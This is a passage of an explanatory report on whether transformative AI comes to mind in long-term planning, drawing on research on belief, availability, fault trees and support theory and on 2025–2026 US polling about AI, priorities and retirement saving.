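# How far transformative AI comes to mind in long-term planning and forecasting

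## What it means for transformative AI to come to mind

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The scale of this effect distinguishes it from the chatbots and coding assistants that people use now. Pollsters, forecasters and AI companies more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though their definitions vary. AGI is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effect on the world, so a person can expect AGI and still doubt that the economy will change much. Either would matter to a plan that runs for decades, but people can take both seriously in conversation and still not think of them when making such a plan.

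A 37-year-old office worker might sincerely tell a pollster that there is an even chance of AGI within 15 years, then spend ten minutes that evening filling in a pension form without thinking about AI. She enters her retirement age, monthly contribution and attitude to investment risk. The form relies on a 30-year projection in which her wages rise a little every year, but by her own estimate there is an even chance that at least half of those years will come after AGI. We can't tell from the form alone whether she filled it in badly or gave the same answers she would have given after an hour's thought about AI.

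### Four questions

Salience is how readily something comes to mind without a prompt. Assent is agreement with a claim, or a probability given to it, once somebody has put the claim. The woman assents to an even chance of AGI, but while she fills in the form AGI has no salience for her at all. Four questions locate the point at which transformative AI drops out between an opinion and a plan:

1. Does transformative AI come to mind?
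2. Do people assent to it when someone raises it?
3. Does it enter the assumptions?
4. Does it change the decision?

These questions apply to a finance ministry or an investment fund as much as to one saver, and a yes to one does not guarantee the answer to any other. Engineers know that dams fail, but Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) noted in *Facts vs. Fears* that new dams were typically built without any calculation of how likely they were to fail, although about 1 in 300 does so when the reservoir first fills. Everyone accepted the possibility, but it was not among the planning assumptions, the statements about the future that a plan takes as given. Conversely, a saver can rely on an assumption about AI that she has never considered, by accepting a default growth rate that an actuary chose years ago with AI in mind.

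Whether AI enters the assumptions is also a separate matter from whether it changes the decision. Suppose that saving leaves the woman better off by an amount *g* in an ordinary future, and worse off by an amount *l* in a future where AGI has made her savings pointless. If *p* is her probability for that second future, saving remains the better choice as long as

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*

At even odds this reduces to *g* > *l*. Saving a monthly sum that she would hardly miss easily meets this condition, because the savings could keep her out of poverty in old age. In that case AGI changes what she expects but not what she should do, so it is not decision-relevant. A larger sacrifice might not meet the condition. (AGI might instead raise the return on savings, which would strengthen the case for saving.) Leaving something out of a plan is therefore a harmful mistake only if considering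 it could have changed the choice, and this has to be argued separately in each case.

### A belief in store and a belief in mind

People can believe something without reflecting on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and only a few of an adult's vast number of beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind, and dispositional or standing the rest of the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow, and it is a standing belief when she is thinking about something else. The distinction applies equally well to the pension saver's even odds, although they are a probability rather than a flat belief.

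Storing beliefs would do no harm if people recalled them whenever they needed them. The same encyclopedia describes belief as involving something close to this: a person who believes that it is raining tends to treat the rain as a fact in any reasoning where it is relevant. The difficulty is noticing when a belief is relevant. A wet coat in the hall is enough to remind someone of rain, but a box marked "retirement age" contains no hint of AGI, so the woman has to make the connection herself.

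A less charitable reading is that she does not quite believe her own answer. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses someone who sincerely avows the intellectual equality of the races but often acts and reacts as though it were false. The paper argues that this person's judgment in the moment differs from how they are disposed to think and act, and that their state of belief is "in-between". In the case of the pension form, this would mean that the pollster recorded a passing judgment and that the saver's habits are also evidence about her beliefs.

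The two readings lead to different predictions about how she would respond to a reminder. If the matter slipped her mind, a reminder at the right moment should lead her to revise the form or give a reason for leaving it alone. If she is in an in-between state, she will probably agree sincerely again and leave the form unchanged.

In *Alief and Belief*, Tamar Gendler (2008) proposed a further state of mind, "alief", for cases in which people's behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. An alief is a cluster of linked associations made up of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers it, and it drives behaviour directly, whereas a belief has to combine with a desire. One of her opening examples is the glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, 4,000 feet above the floor, where visitors may tremble even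 when they are sure the glass will hold.

The saver is a weak example of someone who believes in AGI but alieves in business as usual. The visitor on the walkway trembles despite consciously believing that it is safe, whereas the saver feels no conflict, since nothing has reminded her of AGI. Gendler distinguishes alief from both temporary forgetting and doubt. Alief better describes someone who thinks about AI all day, gives AGI high odds, and still cannot shake the feeling that the 2040s will look like the 2020s. However, Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, calls alief a controversial new category and notes that other philosophers explain the same discordant behaviour by belief alone.

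### Recall, and risks that nobody remembers

Psychologists have studied the same gap by looking at memory. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a rule of thumb in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. The rule generally works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency affects how easily people recall an event.

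In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about, and could not conceive of floods that had never happened. Slovic and colleagues, who cite Kates, also report that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then decline as memories fade, even though the ground is no safer by then.

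Like a flood that has not yet happened, transformative AI is something people cannot recall from experience. Nobody has seen AI transform an economy, and few living people outside the East Asian countries that industrialised quickly have seen any economy transformed within one working life.

News coverage of AI does not necessarily make transformative AI easy to recall. In work that Slovic and colleagues summarise, people estimated the yearly number of deaths from 41 causes, and their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in two newspapers. Holding the true death rates constant raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.85. The researchers cautioned that readers' concerns might also influence editors. If coverage does shape what people recall, heavy coverage of AI should make AI easy to recall. But readers will recall what was covered, such as a chatbot, a share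 price or a hacked company, and none of these is an example of a transformed economy.

People also have little sense of when their memory has misled them. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicides outnumbered suicides in the United States.

Availability explains why a novel event seems unlikely, but it explains less about how people picture the event when they try to imagine it. *Imagining the Future* (2022), by the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, with co-authors, presents a model of this process. In the model, thinking of an event cues past experiences, which compete for retrieval. People use the experiences they recall to simulate the event, and rely more on those that seem more similar to it. Experiences from quite different parts of life can enter the simulation,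 and recalling one can crowd out another. The economists tested the model on a 2020 survey of Americans' beliefs about Covid, then a new danger, and on an experiment that prompted people's memories before asking about the risk of cyberattacks.

If the model holds for AI, someone picturing the economy of 2050 will draw largely on their memories of the arrival of the internet or the smartphone, since those are the closest experiences they have. Both changed daily life a great deal but left pensions much as they were. The model also suggests that two people with the same information about AI might disagree because they have lived through different things. Extending the model from pandemics and cyberattacks to AI is plausible, but neither of its two tests concerned a change that was decades away.

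### What drops out of a list

Most plans start from a document with set headings, such as a pension form, a budget template or a company's risk register. These documents usually have a line at the bottom for anything else. How well does that line prompt people to think of things the headings leave out?

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned tree with three of the six named branches missing. All of them read in the instructions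 that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

A student who noticed that branches were missing from the tree should have moved their share of the failures into "all other problems". In the full tree, that category received 7.8% of the failures, while the starting system, the ignition system and mischief received 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1%. Removing those three branches should therefore have raised "all other problems" to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. The researchers later repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

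| Participants | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The share missing from "other" went to the branches that were still shown. Among students whose tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason, so leaving out branches lowered the overall estimate as well as distorting the shares of individual causes.

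Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, though their figures suggest the mechanics did slightly better than that. The mechanics restored about 15 of the 38 missing percentage points, while students with the same tree restored 6 of 39. Expertise seems to have helped, but the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the difference is weak evidence, and the mechanics still left out well over half of the missing weight. An economist who works from a standard list of growth factors is in a worse position than the mechanics, who had all dealt with faulty ignitions, because no economist has experienced transformative AI.

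*Fault Trees* also found that adding detail to the tree made little difference to people's estimates, but presenting one branch as two raised its perceived importance. A risk register with a single "technology" heading may therefore produce a different judgment from one with separate headings for automation, cybersecurity and advanced AI, even if both cover the same risks. The experiment as a whole implies that a possibility without its own heading will tend to get too little weight, and that adding a catch-all line does not fix this.

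### What a question puts in

If leaving a possibility out lowers its weight, naming it should raise it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of this in *Support Theory* (1994). Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to events. Tversky and Koehler held that people assign them to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of *A* against an alternative *B* is

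*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

The theory assumes that a general description has at most as much support as its parts combined. Listing the parts, called unpacking, therefore tends to raise the judged probability of the thing described and lower that of the alternative.

Suppose someone is asked what will change the economy most by 2050, and for her "AI" has a support of 1 and "something else" has a support of 3. Under the formula, she gives AI a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the question spells out "something else" as war, pandemics, climate change and ageing, and their support adds up to 5, she gives AI 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

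In one experiment of this kind, people judged the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. A second group judged natural causes in three parts, and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes. Those add up to 73% for the same set of deaths.

Doctors also judge possibilities to be less likely when they aren't named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Both groups knew that their figures had to add up to 100%. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second gave the three added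 diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

The effect also appeared in decisions. Medical students in Toronto read about a patient with a fever and a headache and said whether they would order a brain scan. When the description listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said they would. When it also listed four other conditions, including a bleed around the brain, the figure was 32%, even though any of the students could have thought of those conditions unaided.

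Redelmeier and colleagues distinguish two ways that unpacking can work. It can remind people of something they had overlooked, or draw attention to something they already had in mind. To isolate the effect of attention, they asked experienced physicians in Tel Aviv about a heart attack patient. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer. Physicians don't need reminding that a patient might live for five more years, but the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%.

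Participants may have reasonably taken a researcher's decision to name an outcome as a sign that it was worth considering. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect, but they give three reasons why it cannot be the whole explanation. First, the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Second, in non-medical versions of the task, the effect persisted when participants knew that their question had been picked by chance. In one version, the last digit of each participant's telephone number determined which family size's frequency they had to estimate. Third, if being the subject of a question were enough to inflate an outcome's probability, the answers to two complementary questions should also total more than 100%. Toronto students gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay when the question was about survival and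 a 21% chance of dying there when it was about death, for a total of 99%.

That last result limits how far the criticism applies to polls about AI. A plain question about whether AGI will or will not arrive within 15 years has only two answers, and support theory gives no reason to think it must inflate the estimate. Inflation becomes likely when the question describes the arrival of AGI in vivid detail but leaves the alternative as a bare "no", without mentioning slower research, political restrictions or electricity shortages. Some questions produce the opposite error. Laura Macchi and co-authors asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely the reverse was. The two groups' average estimates added up to less than 100%.

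When two wordings of a question produce different answers, we cannot tell from the difference alone which answer is nearer the truth. Estimates for the heart attack patient could be checked against the published record, which showed that every group had overestimated, but no such record exists for AGI. The answer to a prompted question does depend partly on the prompt, sometimes to an alarming degree. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people judged the deadliness of various conditions in four arithmetically equivalent ways. For diabetes, the answers, converted to deaths per 100,000 sufferers, ranged from 52 to 5,666, while the true figure was 800.

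Discussion alone can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues recount how leading researchers in recombinant DNA publicly raised the field's hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it, as the speculation grew wilder and the public lost sight of how hypothetical the dangers were. People probably give transformative AI too little weight in their plans when nobody mentions it, and may give it too much when a question names it. The saver's even odds and the form she filled in without thinking are both imperfect evidence of what she would conclude if she laid out all the possibilities in equal detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors do.

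### How to measure what comes to mind

Asking people whether transformative AI comes to mind makes them think of it, so researchers have to find out indirectly. There are three main ways to do this.

One way to measure whether transformative AI comes to mind is to ask an open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words. Gallup does this when it asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Because the question doesn't list possible answers, it avoids the unpacking effect, but its wording still influences what people say. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich will not name it as a problem, and someone who ranks it fourth may stop after naming two others. Researchers must also decide which answers count, since "technology" or "robots taking jobs" could refer to transformative AI or to supermarket checkout machines. An open-ended question therefore captures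 what people think of first under a particular heading, and misses much of what they would think of next.

Another method compares forecasts made with and without a prompt about transformative AI. A researcher asks for a forecast of economic growth, for example, then mentions transformative AI and asks again, or gives each version of the question to a random half of a sample. Economists make a similar comparison between an unconditional forecast, which should already average over every way the future could go, and a forecast conditional on a stated AI scenario. If merely mentioning AI changes the unconditional forecast, the forecast made without the prompt probably did not give AI its full weight.

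The prompt both reminds people of AI and signals that the researcher considers it important, so the shift in their forecast combines the two effects. A better design would give a comparison group an equally detailed prompt about something else, such as a pandemic. An unchanged forecast is also ambiguous, because the forecaster may have already allowed for AI, may think it will not matter, or may not want to look inconsistent.

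The remaining method is to read what people and organisations have written. Budgets, strategies, actuarial reports and company filings are plentiful, often go back decades, and were written without prompting from a survey researcher. A search for "artificial intelligence" is quick, but it also finds sentences about customer-service chatbots and cautious paragraphs that a lawyer has copied from last year's filing, neither of which shows that anyone had transformative AI in mind. A narrower search for "AGI" will miss an author who discusses the same prospect in other words.

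A document that never mentions transformative AI is even harder to interpret. A forecasting office may have a legal duty to project current policy and established trends. A committee may have discussed AI and dropped it because its members could not agree on a number. An official may fear ridicule, and a company may not want its competitors to know what it expects. In each of these cases, transformative AI came to mind but does not appear in the text. Readers can distinguish these cases from oversight only with other evidence, such as minutes, earlier drafts, interviews with the people who did the work, or a note on method that explains what they excluded and why.

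## Public opinion: what people name unasked and what they say when asked

Every month the polling company Gallup telephones a random sample of at least 1,000 American adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People reply in their own words, and Gallup sorts the replies into nearly 50 categories. An answer about AI would most naturally fall under "Advancement of computers/technology". *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running table of the results, lists this category at less than 0.5% in May, June and July 2026 and at 1% in August, September and October.

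Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 people for its July poll, so less than 0.5% means fewer than six people after weighting. "The government/Poor leadership" led with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, then the economy in general and the cost of living with 11% each. Gallup can count more than one answer per person, so the percentages add up to 133% in July and 137% in October. People still gave only about 1.3 answers each, so the series mostly captures the first thing they say.

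The technology category is a rough measure of concern about AI. It could include other complaints, such as a parent's about smartphones. It may also miss some worries about AI, because an answer that machines will take everyone's job might be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs". But that category had only 1% in July, so even if all those answers were about AI, the two categories together would come to less than 2%.

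Pew Research Center asked registered voters on 6–12 July, in an open-ended question, which one issue they would most like to hear their congressional candidates talk about. In Pew's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), 29% named something economic, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration. AI does not appear on Pew's chart, which omits answers below 4%, so fewer than 4% of voters named it unless Pew's coders put AI answers under other headings.

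In early December 2025 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults to name up to five issues that the government should prioritise in the coming year. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 44% mentioned immigration and 41% mentioned health care. When Gallup asked its question a month later, 10% named immigration and 5% named health care. AP-NORC's headings are broader and its question is about priorities rather than problems, but much of the difference must come from letting people continue past their first answer. Gallup's figure for a subject can therefore be low even when the subject is on many people's minds.

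AP-NORC's summary does not mention AI. It mentions women's rights and abortion, which only 4% of people brought up, because that share had fallen from 16% a year earlier. Just as many people could have brought up AI without the summary mentioning it.

### AI on a list

For its *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the news company Puck asked 1,004 likely voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from a list of 16 in random order. Only 2% chose "Artificial intelligence" first, and another 2% chose it second. If people leave AI out of unprompted answers because they forget about it, a reminder like this should raise its share a good deal.

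| Issue | First choice | First or second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% |
| Political corruption | 17% | 30% |
| Immigration | 10% | 18% |
| The environment and climate change | 2% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 4% |

Everyone who read Puck's list was reminded of AI, but nearly all of them ranked something else above it. So most people who don't mention AI to Gallup probably wouldn't choose it if reminded. The comparison is loose because Gallup samples all adults, while 45% of Puck's likely voters were born before 1965. Still, if Gallup's figure were low mainly because people forgot about AI, Puck should have found far more than 2% choosing it.

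Many of Puck's respondents also had no settled opinion about AI policy. When they rated President Trump's handling of various matters, 22% were unsure about AI, the same share as were unsure about his phone call to the president of FIFA over a footballer's red card. The share was 3% for the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

AI can also rank high when people are given a list. Researchers at Chapman University in California ask a national sample how much they fear each item on a long list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 data, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. No fear about AI had made the top ten before. Both fears ranked above climate change and above not having enough money for the future, which people do plan for.

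Chapman's respondents rated each fear separately, so they could report fearing AI without choosing it over the cost of living. AI also appeared under at least five headings, including its effects on jobs, the environment and personal relationships, and all five ranked in the top 25. Puck's list had one item for AI but divided economic worries among the cost of living, jobs and taxes. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of a fault tree in two made it seem more important, and splitting a topic into several survey items may have a similar effect. Despite their different methods, Chapman and Gallup both found that the leading worry concerned government: corrupt officials topped Chapman's ranking, and complaints about government topped Gallup's.

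### Asked about AI directly

When pollsters ask only about AI, a majority of Americans express concern. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Roser compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026).

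Roser also shows how much the answer options affect the result. Pew offered a middle option, and 37% took it, leaving 52% who were more concerned than excited and 9% who were more excited than concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, with almost nobody in the middle. The positive share is more than four times as large as in Pew's poll, while the negative share differs by only five points. The questions were different, so this is only a hint, but many people who lean towards AI seem to hold that view weakly enough to choose a middle option when one is offered.

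People can dislike AI, or want it to slow down, without believing it will transform the world. They may be thinking of fake videos, homework or a nearby data centre. A few poll questions come closer to transformative AI. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI's growth would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

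The 33% and 73% figures may be consistent, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned but no reason to call the risk high. Neither figure can be used as a probability, and the 33% doesn't mean that a third of the country expects to die.

Taken literally, the 33% of adults who see a high risk of extinction from AI are hard to reconcile with the 1% in Gallup's poll who name AI as the country's most important problem. Some may think the danger is real but decades off. Others may have rated each item on a list of alarming possibilities "high" without much reflection. A third group may be in what Schwitzgebel calls an "in-between" state of belief, sincerely agreeing that AI could kill everyone but not showing it in anything else they say or do. The poll didn't measure how large each group is.

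People can also support an AI policy without making it a priority. Quinnipiac found that 86% of people backed independent safety standards for AI companies, but in Pew's July poll apparently fewer than 4% picked AI as the one thing they wanted candidates to discuss. Respondents could back a safety standard without weighing it against other issues, whereas picking AI as their one topic meant passing over inflation and health care.

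People also separate their own prospects from everyone else's. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. This difference matters for planning because someone who expects AI to harm the country but improve their own life has no obvious reason to change their pension, even if they think of AI when filling in the form.

Party explains some of the differences in these answers. The ABC poll found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, and that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But worry about AI also crosses party lines, as the Associated Press noted of the October AP-NORC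 poll.

In Gallup's July poll, 24% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats named immigration when asked about the country's problems. Voters hear about immigration constantly from politicians who gain by raising it. AI worries supporters of both parties, so neither party can use it as easily against the other, which may be one reason so few people name it. If so, a party that campaigned on AI could raise the share who name it without changing anyone's expectations about 2045.

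### Does a date make a difference?

Planning requires a date, but these questions don't establish when people expect the effects of AI. Someone who sees a high risk of job losses could expect them next year or in the 2070s. Menon and Zhang tested the effect of timing in an experiment with 2,440 US adults. They told three groups that transformative AI would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave a fourth group no message for comparison. Only the 2060 message raised worry.

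That is surprising, since one would expect the nearest date to frighten people most. Perhaps people dismissed 2026 and 2030 as hype but found 2060 believable. The result could also be a fluke, because comparing three messages with none gives three chances to find a difference. If believability is the explanation, people may be less likely to consider AI in a 30-year plan after a warning of imminent upheaval than after a more modest claim about the decades the plan covers.

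### After the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI security incidents and calls for a slowdown from people who run AI companies kept the subject in the news. Gallup's technology category rose from less than 0.5% in July to 1% in August and was still at 1% in October. It is unclear whether the news brought AI to mind.

The change is too small to say. Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 points either way for a sample of this size, but that applies to a share near 50%. For a share *p* the margin is approximately

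4 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / 0.5

which at 1% comes to 0.8 points. A single month's 1% is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.8%. Rounding adds to the trouble, since a change from five people to seven in a sample of 1,200 is enough to turn "less than 0.5%" into 1%. The category had also stood at 1% in April, and in December 2025 too, according to the trend that Gallup (2026) published with its May poll. Three months in a row at 1% might reflect a slight increase. Even the most generous reading of the rounded figures leaves it below 1.5 points.

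Mentions of other subjects have changed much more in the same series. War in the Middle East rose from less than 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. Immigration doubled from 10% in January to 20% in February, and was down to 8% in May. Mentions of fuel prices rose from less than 0.5% to 4% in three months. Gallup's respondents react to the news within weeks, so it matters that a summer of news about AI had so little effect on their answers.

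The concern people expressed when asked about AI was growing at the time, as the title of YouGov's September report indicates. This is compatible with Gallup's finding, because someone can become much more worried about AI and still be more worried about the price of petrol. A direct question about AI will show that change, but Gallup's question will not.

The November elections are a further test, because campaigns can change what voters think about, but when Gallup updated its table on 9 November, the latest figures were still from October. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026), published on 30 November, reported Gallup's first results after the vote. It covered satisfaction with the direction of the country and the popularity of the parties, not AI.

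### What a low figure says about planning

On its own, a Gallup figure of 0% for technology doesn't show whether people forget about AI or put something else first. Gallup would record 0% if none of its respondents had ever heard of AGI, but also if all of them had spent the morning thinking about it and decided that bad government was the more urgent problem.

Gallup's question misses hopeful expectations and lower-ranked worries. It also misses people who expect AI to matter only in 2040, because it is about problems "today". Gallup designed the question to measure political priorities, and it does that well.

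Other problems show a similar gap between how many people name them unasked and how many agree they are serious. In April 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults whether each of several issues was a very big problem for the country. The table compares their answers, reported in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026), with Gallup's open-ended figures for the same month.

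| Problem | Named unprompted (Gallup) | "Very big problem" when asked (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (Pew: its affordability) | 3% | 73% |
| Inflation (Gallup: and cost of living) | 11% | 66% |
| Federal budget deficit (Gallup: and debt) | 2% | 64% |
| Unemployment (Gallup: and jobs) | 2% | 36% |

AI is therefore not unusual in drawing high percentages when a pollster mentions it and very low ones otherwise. The deficit is the best comparison, because many of the harms people fear from government debt also lie years ahead. In October 2026 a pollster asked 2,527 registered voters to choose their top three issues from a list of 21, and 13% included the national debt and government spending (Rowland 2026, *Poll*). Debt gets 2% without a prompt, 13% from a list and 64% when a pollster asks how big a problem it is. AI gets about 1% without a prompt, 4% from Puck's shorter list and majorities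 on several direct questions.

Budget offices project government debt decades ahead, so the 2% doesn't mean that debt is missing from long-term plans. The figure for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, was even lower, at under 0.5% in each of Gallup's polls from January to July 2026. Americans surely still consider it when they work out how to live after 65.

The comparison with debt and Social Security shows that a low Gallup figure is weak evidence of forgetting, but people could still forget AI for the reasons that the experiments on recall and incomplete lists suggest. Debt has its own line in a budget projection, and a retirement calculator may have a field for Social Security, so planners come across both even if they wouldn't have thought of them, whereas the saver's pension form contains no reminder of AI.

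The figure is still some evidence of what people think about from day to day. Rowland asked Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, why voters put prices so far above debt. She replied that everyone feels price rises, whereas debt is more abstract: "People don't think about them in their daily lives." Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries, likewise concluded that daily experience shapes national concerns more powerfully than external indicators alone. Transformative AI is at least as abstract as the debt, and it has not happened yet. People who rarely think about it day to day will probably not think of it unprompted when filling in a pension form either, though this is an inference from Gallup's question, which did not measure it.

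A better test would be to ask about the future without mentioning AI. Pollsters could ask people what they expect to be most different about their country in 2045, and count hopeful answers along with fearful ones. They could also ask people who had just finished a savings plan to list everything they had taken into account. Neither question would set AI against immediate concerns such as this month's petrol price.

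## Households: retirement saving, careers and children

A question about old age comes close to that test, because it concerns the decades in which transformative AI might arrive and doesn't mention AI. In early September, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 American adults and asked the 6,156 under 65 how often they thought about what their life would be like in their 70s and beyond. About a fifth said very or extremely often, 42% said sometimes, and 39% said rarely or never. Many people therefore leave AI out of their thoughts about old age because they rarely think about old age.

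Pew then asked those who thought about it at least sometimes whether it worried them, and the 2,556 people who were at least somewhat worried could say why in their own words. Of these, 28% mentioned general worries about money and 24% mentioned physical or mobility problems. *How Americans Are Thinking About Aging* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) combines the overlapping categories and reports 42% for health, 30% for finances and 16% for family relationships. Coders recorded up to three themes per person, so a mention of AI could be counted even if it was not the person's first worry.

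Pew's results have no separate category for AI. Most answers about it would probably fall under "State of the world" (12%), which also covers wars, politics and the climate, or under "Other" (3%). A coder might have filed under money an answer about losing a job to AI before saving enough. The share who mentioned AI is therefore unknown, but it was probably small, since Pew gave worries about physical appearance their own category when only 1% mentioned them.

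Of the 1,885 people who felt at least somewhat excited about later life and were asked why, 3% (fewer than 60 people) mentioned inventions and technology. They may have been thinking of major advances, such as a cure for ageing, or modest ones, such as better hearing aids.

### Asked whether AI will affect their retirement

Nine months later, the polling company Ipsos asked people directly about AI in a survey for Thrivent, an American financial services company. Ipsos' *Thrivent Financial Retirement Expectations Survey* (2026) covered 2,032 adults in June, of whom 1,487 had not retired. They rated the impact that each of seven things would have on their retirement. For "A.I. reducing the number of available jobs", 56% expected a negative impact, 33% none and 8% a positive one. Younger people were more likely to expect a negative impact. Thrivent's *Retirement Confidence Holds Steady* (2026)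 gives 63% for Generation Z and 59% for millennials, against 49% for both Generation X and baby boomers.

Naming AI in the question does not explain all of the large gap between the Ipsos and Pew results. AI was more prominent in the news by June 2026, and Ipsos asked everyone who had not retired, whereas Pew's coded answers come only from people who were worried. The phrase "A.I. reducing the number of available jobs" also presupposes job losses, so some of the 56% may have meant only that fewer jobs would hurt them, not that they expected AI to cut jobs.

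Ipsos had used the same list a year earlier, which helps in interpreting the answers. The figures are the shares of respondents who saw a negative impact. Retirees rated the impact so far.

| | Not retired, 2025 | Not retired, 2026 | Retired, 2025 | Retired, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 76% | 75% | 57% | 70% |
| Political instability | 66% | 65% | 48% | 61% |
| Changes to Social Security | 64% | 62% | 31% | 36% |
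| Global economic conditions | 62% | 60% | 44% | 54% |
| AI reducing the number of jobs | 53% | 56% | 22% | 29% |
| AI changing the type of work | 45% | 49% | 20% | 29% |
| Advances in healthcare technology | 14% | 14% | 7% | 9% |

Among retired people every figure rose, even the one for healthcare technology. Since 86% of them neither work nor plan to, AI is unlikely to have harmed many of their retirements by changing the type of work people do. Their answers about AI probably reflect general pessimism. The answers from people who had not retired are more informative, because AI was the only subject that worried them more than the year before. But with samples of this size, a change of less than about 3.5 points could plausibly be due to chance, and the two rises were 3 and 4 points.

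People worried about AI but did not become pessimistic about their own plans. Among non-retired people, 58% felt confident that they would have enough money to retire on time, up from 55%. Since 56% expected AI to hurt their retirement by reducing jobs, at least 14% must have held both views. They may expect AI to make retirement harder but still achievable.

Ipsos's figures on saving and retirement plans barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In both years, 46% of adults relied or planned to rely on a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account. The share who had not started saving was 21% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, and expected retirement ages also barely changed. This is weak evidence on whether worry about AI affects saving, because the worry itself rose so little and nobody tracked whether the individuals who worried saved differently from the rest.

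Ipsos asked how rising prices had changed people's retirement, and a third said they expected to retire later or, if already retired, had cut their spending. Among 622 non-retired people who were putting off goals because of day-to-day finances, 47% were delaying saving for retirement, 21% further education and 17% starting or enlarging a family. Ipsos asked nothing similar about AI, and neither Ipsos nor Pew asked questions that would show whether AI has altered decisions about degrees or children.

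### Planning for AI at work but not at home

People who often think about AGI offer better evidence of whether thinking about it changes household plans. On LessWrong, an internet forum where many members expect AGI soon, a user called Yanni asked whether that expectation had changed members' lives beyond their careers and donations. The suggested changes included no longer saving for retirement, renting instead of buying, deciding for or against having children, and taking up smoking.

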